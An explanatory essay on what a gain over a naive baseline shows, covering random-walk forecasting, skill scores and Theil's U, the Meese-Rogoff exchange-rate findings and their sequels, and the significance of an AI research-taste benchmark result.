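# What a gain over a naive baseline shows: the random walk in economics and in AI evaluation

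## What a naive baseline is and what a gain over it measures

A naive baseline is a comparison method that needs no skill. A weather forecaster can predict that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's, a student can guess on a multiple-choice test, and an investor can assume that a price will stay where it is. Evaluators compare models with such methods because a score means little alone. A score of 60% is modest if guessing earns 50%, but remarkable if guessing earns 1%. The practice is old in meteorology and economics. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff made it famous by finding that the leading exchange-rate models forecast no better than the assumption that the rate would not change. AI developers and testers now report gains over many kinds of baselines.

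*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had AI models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared each choice with the preference of an experienced human researcher. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, ten percentage points above the baseline of 50% expected from a coin flip. Other human researchers would have matched them on an estimated 77%. How much the model's gain shows depends on whether a coin flip was the right baseline, how far above 50% anyone could get when the researchers themselves disagree, and whether ten points over 92 pairs is more than luck.

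### The random walk and the no-change forecast

These questions are easiest to study on a series that nobody can predict. A random walk is a series whose next value equals its current value plus an unpredictable shock:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + εₜ₊₁

The shock ε averages zero whatever happened before, and has variance σ². Prices in busy markets come close to this, for a simple reason: traders who could see tomorrow's rise coming would buy today, and the rise would happen today. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a tutorial for people who come to forecasting from machine learning, add wind speed and wind power to the list of near random walks. Some walks also have drift, a constant average change μ per period:

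xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + μ + εₜ₊₁

The no-change forecast sets every future value equal to the current one. (Forecasters also call it the naive forecast, or persistence.) On a random walk without drift, no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error, and the proof takes two lines. Write any rival forecast as xₜ + d, where d is the predicted change, computed from information available at time t. Then

E[(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ − d)²] = E[(εₜ₊₁ − d)²]

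= σ² − 2E[d·εₜ₊₁] + E[d²] = σ² + E[d²]

The middle term vanishes because nothing available at time t helps to predict the shock. The no-change forecast has d = 0 and an expected squared error of σ², while any other forecast has an expected squared error of σ² + E[d²]. A more elaborate method may still have a lower error in a particular sample, but Hewamalage and colleagues attribute any such result to chance, which a large enough data set should reveal.

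This result depends on E[d·ε] being zero. A forecaster with information about the coming shock can make E[d·ε] positive and beat the no-change forecast, so a series is a random walk only relative to some body of information. Drift also puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, which grows with the horizon. Over h steps, its expected squared error is hσ² + h²μ², against hσ² for a forecast that adds the true drift. Suppose daily shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5% and the drift is 0.02% a day. Over one day, the drift contributes a negligible 0.0004 to a total of 0.2504. Over 250 trading days, it contributes 25 to a total of 87.5.

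An out-of-sample test scores a model on data that its builders did not use to fit it. Forecasters insist on one because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match its d to shocks that have already happened, which puts the average of d·ε over the fitting period well above zero even on a pure random walk. On new shocks the advantage disappears. For a time series, forecasters usually split the data by date. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the common practice in neural forecasting, where researchers keep the series in time order. On four of the eight standard data sets, including daily exchange rates, they fit on the first 70% of the data, use the next 10% to choose among versions of the model and test on the last 20%. On the other four the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The test can start from one fixed date, or the starting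 date can roll forward so that the forecaster receives each new value as it arrives.

### Measuring the gain

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between outcomes and forecasts. In an invented example, an exchange-rate index starts at 100 and changes over the next four days.

| Day | Actual value | No-change forecast | Its error | Model's forecast | Its error |
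|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 2 | 101 | 102 | −1 | 102 | −1 |
| 3 | 103 | 101 | 2 | 102 | 1 |
| 4 | 104 | 103 | 1 | 103 | 1 |

The squared errors of the no-change forecast average (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, so its RMSE is 1.58. The model's squared errors average 1, so its RMSE is also 1.

Meteorologists reserve the word "skill" for the comparison between the two. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research partnership, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance, persistence or climatology (the long-run average). The skill score puts a number on it:

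skill score = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error)

Here the score is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. A score of zero means no gain, one means perfect forecasts, and a negative score means the baseline was better. Some forecasters instead use the ratio of root mean square errors, as in lecture slides from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste. The same four forecasts then score 0.37, so a skill score is hard to interpret without its formula.

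Economists more often report Theil's U, the model's RMSE divided by that of the no-change forecast. In the example it is 1/1.58 = 0.63, and anything below 1 is a gain. Unhappily two statistics go by that name. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* sets them side by side on a series that alternates between −1 and 1. One set of forecasts is zero on every date but the last, and misses by about 1 each time. Another is always three times the true value, and misses by 2. The version with the no-change forecast in the denominator, U2, comes out at about 0.5 for the zeros and exactly 1 for the exaggerated forecasts, which is the sensible ranking. The older-looking U1, which runs from 0 to 1 and has the sizes of the forecasts and outcomes in its denominator, comes out at 0.96 for the zeros and 0.50 for the others. Lower is supposed to be better, so U1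 ranks the worse forecasts first. From here on, Theil's U means the ratio to the no-change forecast. (Some textbooks divide every error by the last observed value before squaring, which changes the number a little but leaves the threshold at 1.)

A ratio also solves a problem of units. The yen trades at well over a hundred to the dollar and the euro near one, so the yen would account for almost all of an average of raw errors across the two currencies. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, judged RMSE unreliable, and inappropriate for comparing accuracy across series. Percentage errors have no units, but they fail when a series touches zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show that most of the popular measures become infinite or undefined on two ordinary series that contain zeros, Disney's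 monthly share returns and the sales of a lubricant. They propose dividing each error by the average absolute error that the no-change forecast made, one step ahead, over the fitting period, so that a value of 2 means an error twice that average.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead for forecasts more than one step ahead, because it compares their errors with a one-step error, and forecasts further ahead are harder. On a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so the no-change forecast scores about 5 at 25 steps. A model that scores 4 at that horizon has beaten the no-change forecast, but a reader who takes 1 as the threshold would conclude that it hasn't.

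Forecasts of events need a different measure, since the outcome is a yes or a no. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Forecasts of 80%, 60% and 30%, of which only the 80% event came true, score (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09)/3 = 0.163. A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, which often serves as the baseline. That baseline can be very easy to beat. If only a tenth of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09. A model with a Brier score of 0.12 on that set has a skill score of 0.52 against the 50% forecaster and −0.33 against the 10% forecaster.

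### A fit of 0.994 without any skill

R-squared, the most familiar measure of fit, is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the series. It is also a skill score, with the average of the whole series as the baseline. That baseline is weak for a random walk, because the walk wanders far from its average.

How far can be worked out. The variance of any series equals half the average squared distance between two of its points picked at random. Two points of a random walk that lie k steps apart differ by k independent shocks, so their squared distance averages kσ². Two days picked at random out of n lie about n/3 days apart. The variance around the mean is therefore about nσ²/6, which for 1,000 daily steps is 167σ². Repeating yesterday's value has a mean squared error of σ². Its R-squared is then

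1 − σ²/(167σ²) ≈ 0.994

Individual walks vary around this figure, and nine in ten fall between roughly 0.97 and 0.998. The figure rises with a longer sample, to 0.9994 at 10,000 steps, though the forecasts are no better. A model whose squared errors are 10% larger than those of the no-change forecast still reaches 0.993 over 1,000 steps.

When the evaluator scores the daily changes instead, the no-change forecast has an R-squared of zero, because it predicts a change of zero every day and so accounts for none of the variation in the changes. Both figures are correct. The 0.994 measures how much better it is to know yesterday's value than to know only the average of the past few years, and anyone can look up yesterday's value.

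A chart of the same forecasts is, if anything, more persuasive. Over 1,000 days a random walk typically covers a range of about 50 daily shocks, so a one-day error is about 2% of the height of the plot. The forecast curve is the actual curve shifted right by a thousandth of the width, so the two nearly coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers see the short horizontal distance between the curves, but the forecast error is the vertical distance on a given date, which is far larger at a sharp move. They suggest a scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts, without time. On a long walk, the points in that plot will still lie close to the diagonal, for the same reason that R-squared is high, so a plot of predicted changes against actual changes is a safer check.

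Charts can also make a good forecast look bad. When the forecaster must predict a whole stretch from one date, the no-change forecast is a flat line, which no real price ever follows. It looks like the output of a broken model, even though it is the best forecast available. People also readily see patterns in random price movements. In a well-known demonstration, the economist Burton Malkiel had students invent a share price that started at fifty dollars and moved half a point up or down each day on the toss of a coin. A chartist, someone who forecasts prices from the shapes of their past movements, saw the graph and urged an immediate purchase.

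### Choosing the baseline

R-squared fails on a random walk because its baseline is the mean, but persistence, the forecast of no change, is not always a better baseline. For a series that keeps returning to a stable mean, such as temperature with the seasons removed, let s² be the variance and r the correlation between one value and the next. Forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of s², and persistence gives 2(1 − r)s², which is lower only when r exceeds one half. A weighted average of the two, with weight r on the last value and 1 − r on the mean, does better than either, with an error of (1 − r²)s². At r = 0.5 the three errors are s², s² and 0.75s², so a model that had learned only this average would have a skill score of 0.25 against both standard baselines.

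Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that meteorologists had known these results for more than thirty years, with little if any effect on how they verified forecasts. Machine learning has a similar fault. Hewamalage and colleagues report that papers at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, including some that won best-paper awards, use inadequate benchmarks, such as non-seasonal methods on strongly seasonal series. For hourly electricity demand, the fair naive forecast is the demand at the same hour a day or a week earlier. Ait Yahia and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, which has no parameters to fit, in their experiments.

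Classification tests have the same weakness. If nine in ten correct answers are "no", a method that always outputs "no" scores 90%. A coin flip scores about 50%, so an evaluator who compares a model with a coin flip is using a baseline forty points too low.

### Ceiling, headroom, leakage and luck

The ceiling is the best score that any method could reach on a task, given the information available and any errors in the answer key. On a driftless random walk, the no-change forecast already reaches it. On tests with right answers, the ceiling is usually at or near 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model's 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as having reached the limit. Where people supply the labels, the ceiling must be estimated. Baig and colleagues got their 77% by sampling scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person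 whose preference became the label. When they kept only pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Agreement between two people is also not a strict ceiling, because a good model of what researchers generally prefer could match the labels more often than one researcher does.

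Headroom is the distance between the naive baseline's score and the ceiling. If the ceiling on *TASTE* is 77%, there are 27 points of headroom and Fable 5 covered 37% of them; if the ceiling is 83%, it covered 30%. Anthropic researchers use a similar fraction in a study of automated alignment research, where "safety headroom closed" is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that a method closes. A score close to the baseline does not show how much headroom there is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, every leading AI model scored below 1%, although human testing had shown that every game was solvable. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls.

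Leakage occurs when information about the answers reaches the model before or during the test, and it can be very hard to notice. Suppose an analyst smooths a price series by replacing each price with the average of that day's price and those of the days before and after, and only then splits the data into fitting and test periods. Tomorrow's price equals three times today's smoothed value minus today's and yesterday's prices, so a model with access to those three numbers can forecast a random walk without error. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing, decomposing and normalising the whole series before the split among the common mistakes. For language models, leakage usually comes from the training text, which may contain the test questions or reports of the events to forecast.

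The remaining hazard is multiple testing, because if enough models are tried, some will beat the baseline by luck. One model without skill has a 5% chance of passing a test at the conventional 5% threshold. Among twenty such models, if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On *TASTE*, someone flipping a coin would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs (60%) right about 4% of the time. The best of 19 coin-flippers would do so about half the time. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of models, which raises the score a model needs to about 60 correct pairs (65%). No model reached that score. Baig and colleagues themselves place only Fable 5 outside the range of chance, and narrowly.

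The evidence that that model has some real skill is stronger than its overall score suggests. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more computation on reasoning. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, it scored 69%, which the best of 19 coin-flippers would match less than 2% of the time. That leaves only about four correct answers on the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute part of the trouble on such pairs to the models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. But the 2% doesn't account for the other ways of dividing the 92 pairs, each of which would have been another chance to find a gain.

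## Exchange-rate models against the no-change forecast

The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and by the end of the decade economists had several models of what moved them. These models fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested how well they forecast out of sample. Rogoff (1999), in *Monetary Models of Dollar/Yen/Euro Nominal Exchange Rates*, recalls widespread optimism about such models at the time, which made the negative result seem radical.

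### Three models of the dollar

The three models that Meese and Rogoff chose all start from the demand for money. People want more money when prices or incomes rise, and less when interest rates rise, because cash earns no interest. In logarithms,

m − p = α − λr + φy

where m is the money supply, p the price level, r the short-term interest rate (not in logarithms) and y real income. The same equation holds abroad, with asterisks on the foreign values. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the two price levels. Let s be the logarithm of the dollar price of foreign currency. If goods always cost the same in both countries, a condition known as purchasing power parity, then s equals that difference:

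s = (m − m*) − φ(y − y*) + λ(r − r*)

In the Frenkel-Bilson model, a 1% increase in the US money supply makes foreign currency 1% more expensive. Higher American income strengthens the dollar, since Americans need more dollars for their purchases. A higher American interest rate weakens it, because under the model's assumptions a high rate is a sign of expected inflation.

The Dornbusch-Frankel model drops the assumption that parity always holds. Prices in shops change slowly, so the exchange rate can move away from parity and then return at a rate θ per year. If the American interest rate rises by more than expected inflation, investors buy dollars until the dollar is so strong that they expect it to fall back, and the expected loss offsets the extra interest. With π for expected long-run inflation, the equation becomes

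s = (m − m*) − φ(y − y*) − (1/θ)(r − r*) + (λ + 1/θ)(π − π*)

The two models therefore disagree about the sign of the interest-rate effect. A companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), collects plausible parameter values from earlier research, with λ = 6 and 1/θ = 2 near the middle of the ranges. At those values, one more percentage point on the American interest rate makes the dollar 6% weaker in the Frenkel-Bilson model and, with expected inflation unchanged, 2% stronger in the Dornbusch-Frankel model.

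The Hooper-Morton model adds the accumulated trade balances of the two countries to the Dornbusch-Frankel equation. In this model, an unexpectedly large American surplus implies a lasting rise in the dollar's equilibrium value.

### The 1983 experiment

Meese and Rogoff also tested methods that use little or no economic theory. Six techniques forecast an exchange rate from its own past, and a seventh added an estimated drift to the current rate. A vector autoregression used past values of the exchange rate and of all the variables in the economic models. Meese and Rogoff also used the forward rate as a forecast. This is the price at which banks agree today to exchange currencies on a later date. The naive baseline was the no-change forecast.

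Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 on the dollar's exchange rate against the mark, the pound and the yen, and against a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. They first fitted every model to the data through November 1976 and forecast each exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the data for December 1976, re-estimated every model and made new forecasts, and repeated this for each month to the end of the sample.

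They took steps to prevent leakage. Standard seasonal adjustment uses later months to correct earlier ones, so they worked with unadjusted figures. For the three individual currencies they used the rate on a single day of each month, because monthly averages of a random walk are not a random walk. Successive changes in the averages are positively correlated, and a model could exploit that correlation without containing any information about currencies. Only the trade-weighted dollar was a monthly average.

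Meese and Rogoff did, however, deliberately give the economic models the actual future values of their inputs. These models calculate an exchange rate from money supplies, incomes and interest rates, so forecasting next year's exchange rate normally requires forecasting those figures first. A defender of the models could therefore have blamed a bad result on poor input forecasts, and using the actual values removed this excuse. A forecast of the pound for November 1977 used that month's money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no real forecaster could have had a year earlier.

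They also added part of each model's latest error to its forecast, so that the forecast started near the current rate. Without this correction, the economic models did much worse, especially in one-month forecasts.

Even with both kinds of help, no economic model in the main comparison had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff then replaced the money supplies with price levels, because the link between money and prices had become unstable. This change turns the Frenkel-Bilson model into plain purchasing power parity. The twelve-month errors, approximately in percent, were as follows.

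| Exchange rate | No-change forecast | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

For the pound, Theil's U is 12.51/9.96 = 1.26 for Frenkel-Bilson, 1.23 for Dornbusch-Frankel and 1.48 for Hooper-Morton. The corresponding skill scores in mean squared error are −0.58, −0.52 and −1.20. Hooper-Morton, the model with the most economic content, did worst on this currency. The margins were smaller at one month, where Frenkel-Bilson had an error of 2.57% for the pound against 2.56% for no change. Across the one-, six- and twelve-month horizons, the economic model had the larger error in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other.

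Meese and Rogoff found exceptions in other versions of the test. When they measured expected inflation by the past year's inflation, the Dornbusch-Frankel and Hooper-Morton models beat the no-change forecast for the mark at one month, by 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points. The Hooper-Morton model beat it by 2 points for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months, and one of the time-series methods, applied to detrended data, beat it by 4.8 points for the yen at the same horizon. The largest gain by an economic model was for the yen against the mark at twelve months, where the Dornbusch-Frankel model had an error of 16.0%, compared with 19.4% for the no-change forecast (a Theil's U of 0.82). No method repeated its success across the currencies, and with so many versions a few would have won by luck.

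Meese and Rogoff point out that the no-change forecast itself predicts badly. Its error for the yen was 3.70% at one month and 18.3% at twelve. If the yen followed a driftless random walk, errors would grow with the square root of the horizon, giving only 3.70 × √12 = 12.8% at twelve months. The larger error suggests that the yen moved in one direction for long stretches, a pattern that a better method might have used. But the forecasting period contained only four separate twelve-month changes, too few to tell a pattern from chance. Meese and Rogoff doubted that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly, and they expected some estimated time-series model to outperform the no-change forecast in a large enough sample.

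### Why the models lost

Bad forecasts of the inputs could not explain the result, since the economic models used the true values. True values can still make a model's forecast worse if the influences it leaves out tend to push the exchange rate the opposite way from those it includes. Meese and Rogoff considered four other explanations.

Simultaneity was one possible reason the models forecast poorly. The models treat money supplies and interest rates as causes of the exchange rate, but central banks also change them in response to it, and a regression mixes the two effects. Meese and Rogoff tried instrumental variables, a technique meant to isolate the part of each input that the exchange rate did not influence, but the forecasts were no better than those from simpler methods.

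Another possible explanation was sampling error. The first forecasts rested on only 45 months of data, so the estimated coefficients could have been far from the true ones even if the equations were right. In the companion paper, Meese and Rogoff tested both explanations by taking the coefficients from theory and from earlier studies of money demand and purchasing power parity, and estimating only the constant term. For the Frenkel-Bilson model they tried five values for the effect of income, five for interest rates and six for the share of the last error to carry forward, which makes 150 combinations. They tried 330 combinations for the Dornbusch-Frankel model and 660 for the Hooper-Morton model.

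None of these 1,140 combinations beat the no-change forecast for the mark, the pound or the yen at a horizon under twelve months, although the models were again given the actual future values of their inputs. This is strong evidence against sampling error and simultaneity as the main explanations. The number of combinations strengthens it, because trying many normally makes a lucky win more likely.

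Some combinations beat the no-change forecast at longer horizons. At three years, the best versions of the Dornbusch-Frankel and Hooper-Morton models had errors about 50% lower. Meese and Rogoff warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they could identify the best versions only after seeing the outcomes, and the best coefficients changed from one horizon to another. When they used forecasts of the inputs instead of the true values, more than 90% of the Dornbusch-Frankel combinations did worse than the no-change forecast at every horizon for the pound and the yen.

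The true coefficients may also have shifted during the 1970s, with two oil shocks and several changes of economic policy. Meese and Rogoff tried to allow for this only once, with a time-series method that gave more weight to recent months, and it failed.

The remaining explanation was misspecification, meaning that the equations themselves were wrong. This had several possible causes. Purchasing power parity plainly did not hold from month to month in the 1970s, expected inflation is hard to measure, and investors may demand a varying premium for holding a risky currency. The demand for money looked like the most serious problem. In the companion paper, the difference between the American and foreign money equations failed tests of stability at four separate dates. Yet the models still failed when price levels replaced money. They also failed for exchange rates that did not involve the dollar,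 except the yen against the mark. Meese and Rogoff concluded that any ranking of these causes would be speculative.

### Longer horizons

*Was It Real?* (Meese and Rogoff, 1985) extended the data to June 1984 and added a formal test for overlapping forecasts. The models now did "somewhat less badly". The Dornbusch-Frankel model had a lower error than the no-change forecast for the yen, though the gain fell just short of statistical significance.

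The more promising results came at horizons of several years. In 1995 the economist Nelson Mark measured the gap between the current exchange rate and the value implied by money and income, then used that gap to forecast the change over the coming years, which required no future values of either. His gains over the no-change forecast at long horizons appeared statistically significant.

The arithmetic of slow adjustment shows why the horizon matters. Rogoff puts the half-life of a departure from purchasing power parity at three to four years. Suppose that it is three and a half, that the exchange rate does all the adjusting, and that a forecaster knows both parity and the speed of return exactly. The gap then behaves like the earlier example of a series that keeps returning to a stable mean, with r as the share of the gap that survives to the forecast date. With the same error formulas, the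 highest possible skill score against the no-change forecast is

1 − (1 − r²)/(2(1 − r)) = (1 − r)/2

After one month r is 0.984, so the highest possible skill score is 0.008. This maximum rises to 0.09 at one year and 0.22 at three. At one month, a forecaster who relies on parity can barely improve on the no-change forecast, and any error in the coefficients will easily erase the improvement.

Long horizons have the opposite problem, because thirty years of data contain only ten separate three-year changes. Rogoff describes two replies to Mark along these lines. Lutz Kilian generated artificial data to see how often luck would produce such gains, and found no significant evidence of predictability in Mark's data set. Berkowitz and Giorgianni objected that Mark had assumed a long-run tie between exchange rates and money. When they dropped that assumption, the results were no longer significant.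 In a later comment, Rogoff still counted very long horizons among the models' relatively uncontroversial successes.

Ince and Molodtsova (2013), in *Real-Time Out-of-Sample Exchange Rate Predictability*, tested forecasts of 16 currencies against the dollar, using the economic figures that were public at the time, before later revisions. Forecasts based on purchasing power parity beat the no-change forecast for one currency at a horizon of one quarter and for 13 at four years, which is the pattern that slow adjustment would produce. But the data for the currencies that joined the euro stop at the end of 1998, so they contain only about four non-overlapping four-year changes for each currency.

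Ince and Molodtsova had more success forecasting one quarter ahead with models based on the Taylor rule, a formula in which a central bank raises interest rates when inflation or output is too high. These models suit modern central banks better than older models do, because the banks now set interest rates and let the money supply follow. The Taylor-rule models beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 16 currencies, though Ince and Molodtsova reached this count by combining several versions of the model.

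Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, surveyed the literature and re-ran many of the tests. Rossi concludes that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the method of evaluation. Taylor-rule variables and countries' net foreign assets did best, in linear models with few coefficients to estimate. Purchasing power parity and the monetary models had no success at horizons below two or three years. The driftless random walk was the hardest baseline to beat, and any predictability was usually brief and limited to a few countries. Rossi does not take this as proof that currency markets are efficient. There is a separate dispute about whether failing to beat the random walk shows that a model is wrong.

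### Direction, size and what counts as a win

Cheung, Chinn and Garcia-Pascual (2005), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including some that explain exchange rates by productivity. They measured accuracy by mean squared error in 216 combinations of model, currency, horizon and period. The no-change forecast was significantly better in 63 and the economic model in two. If the two had been equally accurate, chance alone would have produced about eleven significant results in favor of each.

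The models looked better when the researchers tested only whether they could predict if a currency would rise or fall. In 50 of the 216 cases the forecast direction was right significantly more often than a coin flip, and in 23 it was right significantly less often. Part of this success is doubtful, because about two in five of the good results came from versions that again used the true future inputs, and 22 came at a horizon of five years, where successive forecasts overlap and so tend to be right or wrong together. At a horizon of one quarter, there were ten successes in 72 cases, compared with the three or four expected by chance. In *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux*, Cheung, Chinn and colleagues, now including Yi Zhang, later added Taylor-rule models and measures of risk. They again found that no model consistently beat the random walk in squared error, while some predicted direction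 better than chance.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that a currency moves up or down by 1% each month and that a model gets the direction right three times in four. If the model predicts moves of 1%, its squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average 1, the same as for the no-change forecast. The average rises to 3 if it predicts moves of 2%, and falls to 0.75, better than the no-change forecast, if it predicts moves of half a percent. A model with real information can therefore do worse than the no-change forecast because the moves it predicts are too large. Conversely, Meese and Rogoff warned in 1985 that a model that gets many small moves right but misses the large turns may be of little use.

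The distinction also affects what researchers mean when they report beating the random walk. Many of them, including Ince and Molodtsova, use a test by Clark and West. It compares the squared errors of the two forecasts and then adds back the square of the predicted change, to compensate for noise in the estimated coefficients. If e is the actual change and d the predicted one, the quantity under test is

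e² − (e − d)² + d² = 2de

The test statistic has a positive average whenever predicted and actual changes tend to go together. Given enough data, the model that predicts moves of 2% passes the test, although its mean squared error is three times that of the no-change forecast. The test is a legitimate way to check whether the predictors contain any information, but it does not establish that anyone should have preferred the model's forecasts. In *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting* (2008), Rogoff and Vania Stavrakeva argue that many studies had overstated already weak results because they misread such tests and did too few checks on other periods.

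### Machine learning

Machine-learning methods can limit overbold forecasts by shrinking a model's coefficients towards zero. Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, report that these methods produced a gain at one month, where the older models had failed. They forecast ten currencies against the dollar from 1995 to September 2020. For each country they used ten measures, such as inflation and interest rates relative to the United States. They also multiplied each measure by six measures of world conditions, such as currency-market volatility, giving 70 predictors in all.

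Ordinary regression on the 70 predictors gave a mean squared error 8.74% higher than that of the no-change forecast. An elastic net, a regression that shrinks all the coefficients and sets some to zero, gave an error 1.51% lower than no change, and a small neural network gave one 1.74% lower. Averaging the forecasts from these two models increased the gain to 1.86%. The averaged forecast had a lower squared error than no change for all ten currencies, with the largest gain, 3.41%, for the pound. These gains do not depend on the Clark-West adjustment.

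The gain is also small. A 1.86% fall in mean squared error lowers the RMSE by 0.9%, so a typical monthly error of 3% becomes 2.97%. Filippou and colleagues calculate that a cautious investor would still value the forecasts at 2 to 4.5 percentage points of return a year. The gains were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and weaker when the researchers measured currencies against the yen or the Swiss franc. The six years since September 2020 would be a good further test.

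Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, is more pessimistic. Kılıç kept to two standard sets of predictors, the monetary variables and the Taylor-rule variables, and changed only the method, turning the predictors into 12,000 random nonlinear features and heavily shrinking the coefficients. With only twelve months of data to fit, this complex method cut the mean squared error by up to 97% relative to ordinary regression, which forecasts very poorly when fitted to so few observations. The complex method was significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast for three of eight currencies with the Taylor-rule variables (the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen) and only for the yen with the monetary variables. The average skill score across the eight currencies stayed below zero however strongly Kılıç shrank the coefficients.

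Kılıç objects that Filippou and colleagues changed the predictors and the method together, so nobody can tell which produced the gain. Their own comparisons partly answer this. The elastic net without the world conditions had a mean squared error 0.29% higher than that of the no-change forecast, and ordinary regression failed badly even with them. Both the extra information and the shrinkage seem to have been necessary for the gain, while the neural network improved little on the simpler elastic net.

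Several of these researchers also measure trading profits, which are a different test. In Kılıç's study, a strategy based on the Taylor-rule variables, in which each fit used ten years of data, had a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation) of nearly 0.40. The profit became statistically insignificant when the model included a constant term. Without that term, the other coefficients absorbed each currency's average drift, and the strategy earned its return largely by following that drift.

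*AI and Exchange Rate Forecasting* describes a strategy that uses the language models ChatGPT and DeepSeek to measure the strength of each currency's fundamentals from economic data releases, then buys the strong currencies and sells the weak ones. Its Sharpe ratio exceeded 0.7. Such a strategy can profit from a roughly correct ranking of currencies, so its returns do not show that the forecasts would beat the no-change forecast in squared error. Leakage from the models' training text is also hard to rule out.

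## Whether losing to a random walk shows that a model is wrong

The 1983 result, in which exchange-rate models failed to beat a forecast of no change, does not show that the models are wrong. Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, proved that, under plausible conditions, a correct model can itself imply that the exchange rate is nearly a random walk. Economists who knew the true model would then still struggle to beat the no-change forecast.

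### How a correct model can imply a near random walk

The proof applies to the same family of models that Meese and Rogoff tested. Let x stand for the fundamentals, the economic conditions that determine the exchange rate. In the Frenkel-Bilson model these are relative money supplies and incomes, and the exchange rate s equals x plus λ times the difference between the two interest rates. Suppose investors are willing to hold both currencies only if they expect the one that pays less interest to rise by enough to make up the difference. The interest-rate difference then equals the expected change in the exchange rate, and substituting one for the other gives

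sₜ = (1 − b)xₜ + bEₜ[sₜ₊₁], with b = λ/(1 + λ)

Today's exchange rate is a weighted average of today's fundamentals and the rate that investors expect next period. That expected rate depends in turn on next period's fundamentals and on the rate expected after that. Repeating the substitution, and ruling out bubbles that feed on themselves, gives

sₜ = (1 − b)(xₜ + bEₜ[xₜ₊₁] + b²Eₜ[xₜ₊₂] + …)

The discount factor b sets how far ahead investors look. If a period is a quarter and b is 0.5, half the weight falls on the present quarter. If b is 0.98, the present quarter gets 2% of the weight, and quarters five or more years away get two thirds.

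Now suppose that the fundamentals have some momentum, so that each change carries over in part to the next:

Δxₜ = ρΔxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

With ρ = 0.5, last quarter's change accounts for a quarter of the variance of this quarter's, so the fundamentals themselves are far from a random walk. Investors who know ρ expect a change of Δxₜ to bring further changes of ρΔxₜ, ρ²Δxₜ and so on. Adding these to the current level, with the discounting, gives sₜ = xₜ + [bρ/(1 − bρ)]Δxₜ. The change in the exchange rate is then

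Δsₜ = [ρ(1 − b)/(1 − bρ)]Δxₜ₋₁ + [1/(1 − bρ)]εₜ

A forecaster can use only the term in Δxₜ₋₁, and its coefficient goes to zero as b approaches 1. The predictable share of the variance is ρ²(1 − b)²/[1 − ρ² + ρ²(1 − b)²]. The table shows results for ρ = 0.5, after a 1% shock that will eventually raise the fundamentals by 2%.

| Discount factor b | Rise in the exchange rate at once | Predictable rise next quarter | Predictable share of variance |
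|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33% | 0.33% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.82% | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| 0.98 | 1.96% | 0.02% | 0.013% |

When investors care mostly about the distant future, they respond immediately to almost all of the 2% they can foresee, leaving very little to forecast.

Engel and West calculate that if b = 0.5, about 55 quarters of data would be enough to detect that successive changes in the exchange rate are correlated. If b = 0.9, it would take more than 1,600 quarters, or 400 years. Their choice of ρ is generous, since the highest value in the data for the large economies is 0.41.

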